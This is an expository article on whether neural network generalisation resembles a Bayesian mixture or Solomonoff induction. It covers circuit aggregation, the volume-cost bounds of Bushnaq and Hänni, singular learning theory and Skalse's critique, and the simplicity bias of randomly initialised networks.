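# Bayesian mixture and circuit-selection accounts of how neural networks generalise

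## Circuits, Bayesian mixtures and Solomonoff induction

Bayesian mixture and circuit-selection accounts of generalisation try to explain why a trained neural network predicts well on data outside its training set. They describe the network as a collection of small computations. Training determines how much each computation matters, and the network's answer is roughly the sum of their outputs. The Bayesian mixture, which statisticians have long studied, works in a similar way. It averages the forecasts of many hypotheses and shifts weight toward those that have predicted better. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian mixture of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more initial weight on shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff described it in the 1960s, and no computer can carry it out in full.

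The resemblance is hard to make precise. Theorems support some of it and experiments with small networks support other parts, but much of it is still analogy.

### The generalisation puzzle

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some training examples, calculates what small change to each weight would lower that error, makes all the changes at once, and repeats. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as detecting an edge in an image or copying a word from earlier in a text.

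The puzzle appears even in a toy problem, such as learning a yes/no function of seven bits. Suppose the training set gives the right answers for 64 of the 128 possible inputs. It leaves the other 64 answers open, so $2^{64}$ functions, about 18 billion billion, fit it perfectly and differ only on the remaining inputs. Their average accuracy on those inputs is exactly one half. A large enough network can represent any of these functions, and training error alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. Yet when the target function has some structure, training tends to find functions that get most of the remaining inputs right.

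Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosopher's review of the subject, describes this "generalization puzzle" as the apparent inability of classical machine learning theory to account for the success of deep networks. He also recalls that theory's basic lesson that every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, a set of restrictive assumptions that suit some kinds of data and fail on others. A network that generalises must therefore have such a bias, and the obvious candidate is a preference for simple functions. A high parameter count doesn't by itself mean that a network has learned something complicated. Describing millions of parameters can take a lot of information, but the experiments in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) showed that deep networks can compress their training data even when the encoding of the parameters is included in the total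 length.

### Hänni's proposal

The plainest version of the circuit account comes from *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an edited group chat between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, posted on LessWrong. Hänni suggests that a trained network produces an output by running all of its many small computations and aggregating the results. A Solomonoff inductor does much the same once it has discarded every program that has made a wrong prediction, since it runs the remaining programs and pools their predictions of the next bit. In this analogy, training corresponds to the discarding, because that is when the network acquires the computations it will use.

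Hänni was thinking of networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group, where Vaintrob thought it plausible that each circuit does only somewhat better than chance and that the signal exceeds the noise once enough circuits add up. He also meant that the weights must contain the weighted sum of simple computations, with parts that an investigator could find, and not just that the network's behaviour must match such a sum.

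Bushnaq's account, which set off the discussion, differs from Hänni's. He had given a small talk at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which he treated each complete setting of a network's weights as one program. On this account, simple functions correspond to more settings, and so to more volume in parameter space, and training is a way to find a setting that a Bayesian would favour with little compute. The mixture ranges over whole networks, and the trained network is one member of it. In Hänni's account, the hypotheses are circuits inside a single network, and the network itself averages over them. Either account could be true without the other. Training might reliably find simple functions but implement each one as a single computation that can't be split up. Or a network might consist of hundreds of circuits that gradient descent picked for reasons unrelated to any simplicity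 prior.

None of the three presented any of this as settled. Bushnaq wrote that his slides were props for a talk, that they told an oversimplified story, and that readers should take them with "LARGE QUANTITIES OF SALT". In a February 2025 follow-up, *Proof idea: SLT to AIT*, he sketched a possible proof of part of the story and again asked readers not to take it too seriously yet. SLT is singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning on models such as neural networks, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, the field to which Solomonoff induction belongs. Hänni, who put the circuit analogy most clearly, called his own picture naive because it leaves out interactions between circuits. He also doubted Bushnaq's story as an explanation of generalisation, because gradient descent is a local search and Bayesian updating is not.

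In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) propose that the Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, approximates Solomonoff induction more closely than other sequence predictors do. They treat separately whether a trained Transformer does this when it makes predictions and whether gradient descent does it during training. In support, they cite constructions showing that neural networks can emulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But a network's ability to represent a program is little evidence that training will find it, and the experiments they cite against the hypothesis are more direct. In one, Transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed, finite memory and worse on tasks that need richer kinds. In another, researchers trained several architectures on data sampled from a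 universal Turing machine. The Transformers often performed best on sequences no longer than those in training, but were often the worst on longer ones. Young and Witbrock suspect that the way this particular model encoded positions partly explains the failure. They also offer a fallback hypothesis, that a Transformer is a mixture over simpler machines, such as finite-state automata, rather than over all programs. The choice of machines matters a good deal because a mixture's guarantees hold only relative to the hypotheses it contains.

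### How a Bayesian mixture predicts

Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, one at a time, by giving a probability for each possible next bit. A hypothesis $\mu_i$ assigns a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite sequence $x$. Take a list of hypotheses and give each one a prior weight $w(i) > 0$, so that the weights sum to 1. The mixture then assigns to $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x),$$

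and its forecast for the next bit is the ratio of $\xi$ for the longer sequence to $\xi$ for the sequence so far. The same forecast comes out of a running average. Write $w_t(i)$ for the posterior weight of hypothesis $i$ after $t$ bits, with $w_0(i) = w(i)$. Then

$$\xi(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_i w_t(i)\,\mu_i(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}), \qquad w_{t+1}(i) = \frac{w_t(i)\,\mu_i(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})}.$$

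A hypothesis gains weight when it assigned the observed bit a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned a lower one.

The usual score for such forecasts is log loss, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came. A confident correct forecast costs almost nothing, a fifty-fifty forecast costs one bit, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Let $L_\xi(x)$ be the mixture's total loss over a sequence and $L_i(x)$ that of hypothesis $i$. Sterkenburg gives the central guarantee, with its short proof:

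$$L_\xi(x) - L_i(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 w(i).$$

Logarithms of successive conditional probabilities add up, so a predictor's total loss on $x$ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole of $x$. The mixture probability $\xi(x)$ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w(i)\mu_i(x)$, so it is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms gives the bound. It holds for every hypothesis in the list and for every sequence, even if none of the hypotheses is true. The right-hand side doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, so the excess loss per bit shrinks toward zero.

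In a small example, three predictors assign constant probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the next bit being 1, and their prior weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. The observed sequence is 1, 1, 1.

| Bits seen | Weight of the 0.9 predictor | Weight of the 0.5 predictor | Weight of the 0.1 predictor | Mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
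| 1 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.660 |
| 1, 1 | 0.614 | 0.379 | 0.008 | 0.742 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.744 | 0.255 | 0.001 | 0.797 |

The mixture's losses on the three bits are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.43, a total of 2.03 bits. The best member, the 0.9 predictor, lost 0.46 bits, so the gap is 1.57 bits. This is 0.43 bits below the bound of $-\log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits, and the difference equals $-\log_2 0.744$, where 0.744 is that member's posterior weight. In general, the gap is below the bound by minus the logarithm of the member's posterior weight, so it reaches the bound only as the mixture becomes certain of that member.

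Since $\xi(x)$ is a weighted average of the $\mu_i(x)$, it can't be larger than the largest of them. A Bayesian mixture's total log loss can therefore come close to that of its best member, but it can't be lower. This is awkward for an account in which many weak circuits add up to a strong network.

Hänni's description of elimination fits the special case where each hypothesis predicts a definite bit rather than a probability. A hypothesis that predicted the observed bit keeps its weight, and one that predicted the other bit drops to zero. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, compares several ways of predicting from the surviving hypotheses. The simplest is to number the hypotheses and always use the lowest-numbered survivor. If the true hypothesis is number $m$, this method makes at most $m-1$ mistakes, and in some cases it makes all of them. A majority vote among the survivors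 makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes with $N$ hypotheses, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining. With 1,024 hypotheses, the vote makes at most 10 mistakes, while the first method could make 1,023.

The vote also works for infinitely many hypotheses if they are weighted. Each mistake then removes at least half of the surviving weight, and the true hypothesis $m$ always survives, so the number of mistakes on a binary sequence is at most $\log_2(1/w(m))$. Both methods eliminate hypotheses in the same way, so the improvement comes entirely from aggregating those that remain. If trained networks aggregate many circuits, they might have a similar advantage over a procedure that selects one good circuit and discards the rest.

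### Solomonoff induction

A mixture needs a list of hypotheses and a prior, and the quality of the bound depends on both. Solomonoff proposed deriving them from computation, using a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written for any other machine. The abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) describes a prior that depends on the lengths of the inputs such a machine needs to print the sequence of interest. The abstract also concedes that the paper contains few rigorous results. Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous some years later.

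The modern definition uses a machine $U$ that reads its program from left to right, writes its output from left to right, and need never stop. The probability of a sequence $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over programs $p$ that make $U$ print something beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. To avoid double counting, as Solomonoff explains in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), the sum leaves out any program that would still print $x$ without its last bit. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is simply the chance that $\ell(p)$ coin flips spell out $p$. So $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal machine running on random input prints $x$ first. An abstract in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications* turns this into a recipe: feed random bits to the machine until some input produces the data seen so far, then keep feeding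 random bits to that input and see whether a 0 or a 1 comes out next. The relative frequency of the two outcomes is the forecast. The first half of the recipe is the elimination in Hänni's analogy and the second half is the aggregation.

Hutter shows that on any sequence that some program $p$ prints, the total log loss of $M$ is at most $\ell(p)$, which is the earlier bound with $w = 2^{-\ell(p)}$. The shortest such program gives the best bound, so if the shortest program for an infinite sequence has 1,000 bits, the total log loss on that sequence is at most 1,000 bits. The length of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal machine is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, a notion that Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently of Solomonoff. A million digits of $\pi$ have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program computes them, while a million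 coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

The theory also covers noisy data. The key step is again that the mixture is at least as large as any one of its terms. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states this as $M(y) \ge 2^{-\ell(\langle T\rangle)} P_T(y)$, where $\langle T\rangle$ is the binary code of a machine $T$ and $P_T(y)$ is the probability that $T$ prints $y$ first when it runs on coin flips. An inequality of this kind implies that if a computable random process $\mu$ with Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ generates the data, the expected squared differences between $M$'s forecasts and the true probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence, are at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant.

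Neural networks mostly learn from pairs, an image and its label or a question and its answer, and Solomonoff's 2008 paper contains a version for that setting. Given $n$ pairs $(Q_i, A_i)$ and a new question, the probability of an answer is, apart from normalisation,

$$\sum_j a_0^j \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} O^j(A_i\mid Q_i)\right] O^j(A_{n+1}\mid Q_{n+1}).$$

Here $O^j$ is the $j$-th function from questions to probabilities of answers, and its prior weight $a_0^j$ is about 2 to the power of minus its description length. The comparison with networks uses only the formula's prior, its factor that rewards fit to the training set, and its sum over functions. If a process with a $k$-bit description generates the answers, the total expected squared error stays below $k \ln 2$.

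Solomonoff warns that if a system is trained on algebra until its errors are tiny and then switched to linguistics, its errors will jump. The theorem still holds because a process that answers both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that only does algebra, so $k$ is larger than it seemed from algebra alone.

#### A uniform prior that favours short programs

The preference for simplicity in the factor $2^{-\ell(p)}$ can arise from a uniform prior, without being written in by hand. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) starts with a uniform prior over all programs of fixed length $T$, so that each has weight $2^{-T}$, and runs them on a plain machine, which doesn't require programs to mark where they end. Suppose the first 20 bits of a 100-bit program determine everything it does. The other 80 bits can be filled in $2^{80}$ ways without changing the behaviour, so together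 these programs hold a share $2^{80}/2^{100} = 2^{-20}$ of the prior. A behaviour that needs 30 bits has only $2^{70}$ such programs and a share of $2^{-30}$, about a thousand times less. As $T$ goes to infinity, the uniform prior on the plain machine becomes equivalent to the length-weighted one.

In the toy problem of the 128 inputs, a uniform prior over functions gave coin-flip accuracy outside the training set, and more training data would not have helped. A uniform prior over programs instead strongly favours simple functions, because more programs compute them. Hutter makes the same point about the no-free-lunch theorems, which use a uniform distribution to show that no universal learner exists. His distribution is also uniform, but it is over the programs given to a universal machine, which then outputs the data. Bushnaq hopes that running a neural network with random weights has a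 similar effect.

### Uncomputability and the choice of machine

No algorithm can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the infinite sum is not the only obstacle. Sterkenburg gives a short argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a computable predictor eventually predicted every computable sequence correctly, we could build a sequence by computing its forecast at each step and then writing down a bit to which it gave probability one half or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never converges on the right answers, so no such predictor exists. Levin's version comes as close to being computable as possible, since a computer can approach $M(x)$ from below with better and better estimates. But a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, and its estimates can rise and fall with no indication of how close they are to the true value.

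In practice one has to approximate, and Solomonoff proposes keeping a finite number of terms with large weight. He notes that nobody can know whether a given term has the maximum weight. The practical task is then to find, in the time available, a set of functions whose combined weight is as large as possible. This roughly describes what training would have to do if Hänni is right.

Bushnaq instead limits each program to a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, which makes the procedure computable, though it still requires an impractical amount of computation. This weakens the guarantee to cover only programs that run within those limits. The inductor's total loss is at most the loss of any such program plus that program's description length. If none of these programs predicts the data well, the bound is not useful. This bounded version seems the right one to compare with neural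 networks, since a network also does a fixed amount of computation per prediction.

Sterkenburg's more serious objection is that the comparison is uninformative even in principle, because description lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching from one machine to another changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every object by at most a constant, but with a suitable choice of machines the difference for a particular data set can be as large as one likes. Hutter holds that any "reasonable" machine will do for long sequences, though he admits that predictions for short ones can be arbitrary. Sterkenburg argues that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. In that case the statement that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction rules nothing out. He also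 argues that the proof of reliability relies only on the mixture giving some weight to every hypothesis, not on its preference for simplicity.

This objection looks right when applied to the slogan in the title of the LessWrong discussion. It is weaker against Hänni's proposal, which concerns particular circuits with a particular prior and could turn out false. Sterkenburg grants that it is worthwhile to find a network's actual bias and work out which data it suits, but he thinks that attaching Solomonoff's name to this work adds little. To meet the objection, anyone who makes the comparison has to say which hypotheses the network mixes and what weights they start with.

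### Prior weight, selection, aggregation and interaction

The analogy makes separate claims, each of which can fail on its own. One concerns prior weight. Solomonoff induction defines a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length. A network has only an architecture and a rule for drawing the initial weights, so whether it favours simple functions, and in what sense they are simple, has to be proved or measured.

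Most of Hänni and Vaintrob's doubts are about selection. A Bayesian update scores every hypothesis on every data point. Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the weights and moves in small steps, so a circuit has to be reachable as well as good. Training might be unable to reach a simple function even when that function has a large share of the prior.

A Bayesian mixture averages its components' probabilities, but a network typically adds up its circuits' contributions to the logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities at the end. If two circuits each put 0.9 on the right answer out of two, a mixture of them also gives it 0.9. Adding their logits multiplies the odds, nine to one times nine to one, which gives about 0.988. A sum of weak circuits can therefore do better than any one of them, whereas a Bayesian mixture can never have a lower total log loss than its best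 component. Hänni's description of group multiplication, with its many circuits that are each barely better than chance, sounds closer to a vote among noisy witnesses than to Bayesian averaging.

Interaction is any effect that one circuit has on another. Hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture do not interact. The ratio between the weights of two hypotheses depends only on their priors and how well each has predicted the data, so in the example above the 0.9 predictor would end up with 2.9 times the weight of the 0.5 predictor even without the third predictor. Circuits in a network share parameters and train against a common error, so when some circuits reduce that error, they change the gradient that reaches the others.

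## Why simple functions get more prior weight in a neural network

Under a uniform prior over fixed-length programs, short programs get more prior probability because their unused bits can take any value. The same argument applies, at least roughly, to neural networks. If a function needs only some of a network's weights, the others can vary without changing it. The function then takes up more of parameter space, so a random draw of the weights is more likely to produce it.

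Suppose a small network has seven inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every hidden neuron has seven incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is 0, the neuron has no effect on the output, and its incoming weights can take any of $3^7 = 2{,}187$ settings. A function that needs two particular neurons fixes all 16 of their weights and fixes the outgoing weights of the other eight neurons at 0. With 24 weights fixed, its prior probability is $3^{-24}$, or about $2^{-38}$. A function that needs five neurons fixes 45 weights and has a probability of about $2^{-71}$, so each extra neuron divides the probability by about $2^{11}$. The real probabilities are higher, because the neurons can come in any order and quite different settings can compute the same function.

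The match with programs isn't perfect even here. A machine never reads the bits after the end of a short program, so they can't affect the output. An idle neuron can affect the output unless its outgoing weight is 0, and fixing that weight takes only about 1.6 bits per neuron in this example.

The effect extends beyond toy networks. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a proof about wide feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers once, without loops. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that functions a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large part of the wide network's parameter space.

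### Volume cost

To state any of this precisely, we need to separate a network's weights from the function it computes. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map as the rule

$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a complete setting of the weights and $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes with those weights. A prior over weights, such as the distribution used for random initialisation, then gives a prior over functions. The prior probability of a function is the share of parameter volume that the map sends to it.

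Networks that output probabilities almost never agree exactly, so Bushnaq allows a tolerance. Pick a reference setting $\theta^*$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $R$ be the set of all settings whose log-probabilities stay within $\varepsilon$ bits of the reference network's for every possible input and label:

$$R = \{\theta : |\log_2 f_\theta(y\mid x) - \log_2 f_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } x, y\}.$$

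The volume cost of the reference network is

$$C(\theta^*,\varepsilon) = -\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(R)}{\mathrm{vol}(\Theta)}.$$

If one setting in 1,024 is close enough, the volume penalty is 10 bits. This penalty has the same role as program length in Solomonoff induction.

### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq's 2025 bound applies to a learner that starts with a uniform prior over the weights, updates by Bayes' rule after each yes-or-no label, and predicts the next label by averaging over all weight settings. The proof is the mixture argument from the previous section, with an integral in place of the sum.

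Multiply together the probabilities that the learner gives to the $N$ labels as they arrive. Because the learner updates by Bayes' rule, this product equals the prior average of the probability that each setting gives to the whole list:

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid x_n, \text{earlier data}) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(\Theta)} \int_\Theta \prod_{n=1}^{N} f_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\, d\theta.$$

The integrand is never negative, so throwing away every setting outside $R$ can only make the right-hand side smaller. Inside $R$, each label gets at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times the probability that the reference network gives it, and the whole list gets at least $2^{-N\varepsilon}$ times as much. What remains is therefore at least

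$$2^{-C(\theta^*,\varepsilon)} \cdot 2^{-N\varepsilon} \prod_{n=1}^{N} f_{\theta^*}(y_n\mid x_n).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the products into total log losses:

$$L_{\text{learner}} \;\le\; C(\theta^*,\varepsilon) + N\varepsilon + L_{\theta^*}.$$

Bushnaq states the result for expected log loss, or cross-entropy. This version follows from averaging over the labels the true process might produce. The learner's total cross-entropy is at most the sum of the reference network's cross-entropy, its volume cost, and $N$ times the tolerance.

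Suppose that a fraction $2^{-200}$ of the prior volume matches a good reference network to within 0.001 bits per label, and that there are 10,000 labels. The learner then loses at most $200 + 10 = 210$ bits more than the reference network, or 0.021 bits per label. With a million labels, the tolerance term alone would be 1,000 bits, so a smaller tolerance $\varepsilon$ would probably give a tighter bound, even though it would increase the volume term. The bound holds for every reference network and tolerance, so one can use whichever combination gives the smallest total.

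### What the bound leaves open

The proof doesn't rely on layers or neurons. It works for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, as Bushnaq points out. So the bound can't explain why neural networks generalise better than other models. The explanation has to come from which functions get more prior weight, which the bound doesn't specify.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Guessing gives a loss of one bit per label, so with 10,000 labels, a volume term above 10,000 bits guarantees nothing better than guessing. Fixing one weight to within a thousandth of its range adds about 10 bits. The 200 bits in the example would cover about 20 such weights, while a network that needed a million of them would have a volume term of about 10 million bits. The bound is useful only if a good predictor leaves nearly all of the weights, or combinations of them,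 close to unconstrained.

The result has the advantage of making no assumption about where the inputs come from. Singular learning theory normally assumes that training and test inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it is hard to apply to a classifier that learned from outdoor photographs of animals and must now classify indoor ones. Bushnaq's bound covers both kinds of photograph in any order. This generality requires $R$ to contain only settings that agree with the reference network on every possible input. If some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, the definition can exclude them, which may increase the volume of $R$.

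But the guarantee limits only cumulative error, and only for a learner that keeps updating. Suppose the first 9,000 photographs are outdoor and the last 1,000 are indoor, and the reference network gets nearly all of them right. The bound allows all 210 bits of the learner's error to fall on the first 30 indoor photographs, at seven bits each, which means giving the right answer a probability of 1 in 128 every time. The learner would then have to recover, but a network with frozen weights gets no such correction and might keep making the same mistakes on every indoor photograph. So the theorem gives much less protection against a shift in deployment than its lack of a distributional assumption suggests. It also concerns exact Bayesian updating, so applying it to gradient descent takes a separate argument.

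### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory has its own version of volume cost. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the share of prior volume in which the network's predictions diverge from the true label probabilities by less than $\varepsilon$, averaged over the training distribution. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$-\log_2 V(\varepsilon) = \lambda \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \text{smaller terms},$$

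and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance costs about $\lambda$ more bits. In a model with $d$ parameters that all matter separately, the divergence grows with the square of the distance from the best setting, so the volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{d/2}$ and $\lambda = d/2$. Redundant parameters bring $\lambda$ down, which is why people often describe it as an effective number of parameters.

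The main difference between volume cost and $V(\varepsilon)$ is that volume cost is stricter. It requires agreement on all inputs, while $V(\varepsilon)$ averages over the training distribution. When the reference network has the true probabilities, every parameter setting that agrees with it on all inputs also agrees on average. The stricter set is therefore no larger, and its cost in bits is at least as high. Bushnaq's guess that the volume cost will usually be the smaller of the two quantities therefore looks like a slip.

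He leaves open whether volume cost follows a similar law, $C \approx \lambda' \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, for small tolerances. If it does, the best tolerance in his bound is proportional to $1/N$, and each doubling of the data adds only about $\lambda'$ bits to the learner's total excess loss. He also asks whether the sampling methods used to estimate $\lambda$ in real networks could estimate volume cost too. Nobody seems to have measured $C$ for a network of practical size yet.

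### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

A central theorem of singular learning theory is that, as the amount of data goes to infinity, parameter settings with a low learning coefficient $\lambda$ come to dominate the Bayesian posterior. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that this doesn't prove that networks prefer simple functions, because settings with a low $\lambda$ don't have to produce simple functions.

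We can see this in a family with a single parameter. Let $f_\theta(x) = x^4 + \theta^3(1 - x^4)$ for inputs between 0 and 1, with $\theta$ uniform between −2 and 2. At $\theta = 0$ the function is $x^4$, and at $\theta = 1$ it is the constant 1. The function is within 0.001 of $x^4$ when $\theta$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval of width 0.2, but it is within 0.001 of the constant only on an interval of width about 0.0007. The more complicated function, $x^4$, therefore gets about 300 times the volume. For squared error, its learning coefficient is 1/6, compared with 1/2 for the constant. Skalse's own example is a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four, and he extends it to one with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

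He argues that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over parameters and its parameter-function map, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. He adds that the limit of infinite data is the wrong case to study, because classical theory already explains why a learner with enough data generalises, and the puzzle is why neural networks generalise from small amounts of data.

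Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, replied that $\lambda$ measures how many bits it takes to refine an almost correct setting of a particular model into a slightly better one, and that it was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in isolation. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all. He agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, and said he had met people who wrongly believed that it did. Skalse said that this was exactly his criticism.

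Murfet still sees some progress on the harder question. A theorem by Sumio Watanabe, who founded the field, expresses a form of expected test error as

$$G_n = L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the solution, $\nu$ is a second quantity from the theory called the singular fluctuation, and $n$ is the number of samples. So one can ask why networks on natural data have low values of these three quantities. Skalse accepted that the reduction is non-trivial but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would get further.

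Other commenters called the polynomial example pathological, and Skalse agreed. One commenter gave a good reason to expect networks to behave differently. ReLU neurons output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, so when a network of them computes a function of one variable, the graph consists of straight pieces joined at corners. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the corner between them disappears, and the hidden joint can slide along the line without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden joints, so their parameters have more freedom to vary. In the polynomial machine, every parameter setting has the same kind of freedom, however simple or complicated its function is.

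I think Skalse is right on the narrow point that the theorems alone don't connect volume with simplicity, and that any such connection must come from facts about networks. Once someone has those facts, $\lambda$ may still be useful for measuring the volume.

### Complex functions can't be cheap, but simple ones can be expensive

Skalse's alternative explanation is that the parameter-function map of a neural network is exponentially biased towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. A commenter under his post observed that half of this bias is automatic. Suppose that a short program describes the network and its prior over weights. From that description, one can in principle compute the prior probability $P(f)$ of every function and build a code in which the word for $f$ has about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits. The description of the network followed by this word picks out $f$, so

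$$K(f) \le -\log_2 P(f) + c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c},$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$ and $c$ is mostly the length of the network's description. A complex function therefore can't have a large share of the prior.

The same is true of polynomials, or of any other family with a short description, so this isn't specific to networks. The inequality also gives no lower limit, so a function with a very short program might still take up almost no volume. The commenter suggested that good architectures have fewer such functions than bad ones.

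Bushnaq's two conjectures correspond to the two directions. Bushnaq asks whether changing from programs to networks does as little harm as changing from one bounded universal machine to another. When the machine changes, the new one can simulate a program that took $t$ steps on the old one in about $t \log t$ steps, and the bound on total loss grows only by the length of the simulator.

Conjecture 1 is that an inductor over bounded programs predicts about as well as any given network. Its excess loss would be at most the sum of the network's volume cost, the length of a program that describes the architecture, and terms for tolerance and rounding. This would mean that functions with a large volume share have short programs, which is the direction the coding argument supports. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true. With enough time and memory, a universal machine can simulate any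 network to any precision.

Conjecture 2 goes from programs to networks. For any program that the bounded machine can run, a Bayesian learner over networks would have an excess loss of at most the program's length, plus a term for building that machine inside the network, plus a tolerance term. Short programs would then always get a large share of the volume. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since many can't simulate a universal machine. He doubts, for example, that a uniform prior over the coefficients of polynomials acts much like a prior over programs.

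He first thought restricting the conjecture to architectures that can simulate a bounded universal machine would be enough. Recurrent networks and Transformers that write out intermediate steps can both do this. But when he tried to prove the conjecture for Transformers, he had trouble designing the simulation so that unused parameters never interfere, whatever their values. His attempts kept multiplying the program length by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.5, a 1,000-bit program would get a weight of $2^{-1500}$ instead of $2^{-1000}$, and the learner could lose 500 more bits before catching up. This is a continuous version of the switching-off penalty in the ten-neuron example. Ebtekar and colleagues also regard it as an open question whether the volume advantage of narrow networks extends to all short programs.

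### The fixed-architecture objection

Some critics reject the comparison with programs altogether. They point out that deep learning adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching over programs or Boolean circuits of different lengths. Priors that reward shortness would therefore seem not to apply.

The padding argument already gives all programs the same length, so it covers the part about size. A behaviour counts as short here if it fixes few bits, however many are available. Bushnaq's bounded machines also have a fixed limit on running time.

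The objection is stronger when it concerns structure. An ordinary feedforward network can't loop, so a function with a short program that repeats one step a thousand times may need a great many weights. For such networks, the size of the smallest Boolean circuit is a more natural measure than program length, and Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something close to that. The critics are right that we have to study the network itself to learn its prior, and can't derive it from the theory of Turing machines.

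How simple a function is also depends partly on the architecture. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring program length relative to the information that a learner already has. For a program with a command line and an internet connection, a large software library has a short description because a short command can download it. For an untrained network, the information might consist of common computing operations, while for a pretrained one it could include the trained weights. This partly answers the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, but it means that "simple" has a different meaning for each learner.

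### Measuring the prior of an untrained network

To measure a network's prior over functions, one can draw random weights many times and record which function comes out. The usual test bed is the toy problem of the previous section, yes/no functions of seven bits. Each function is a string of 128 output bits, so there are $2^{128}$ of them, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Valle-Pérez and his co-authors found that the probability of a function falls off roughly exponentially with its complexity,

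$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $\tilde K$ stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. Their stand-in is a Lempel-Ziv measure, which roughly counts the new phrases that a compressor meets as it reads through the string.

The bias in these small networks is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the coding inequality. No function in this set has a complexity much above 128 bits, which is 16 characters of text, and a description of the network in any ordinary programming language would be longer than that. The constant $c$ therefore outweighs the complexity term, and the inequality allows any prior.

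Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that random networks favour functions that give the same answer on most inputs, and that this bias gets stronger with each additional ReLU layer in the limit of infinite width. Low entropy is a narrow kind of simplicity, however. The function that copies its first input bit is very simple, but it outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs and so has the highest possible entropy. The paper also gives a formula for how wide a network must be to represent every Boolean function, which comes to 15 neurons per layer for seven inputs and ten hidden layers.

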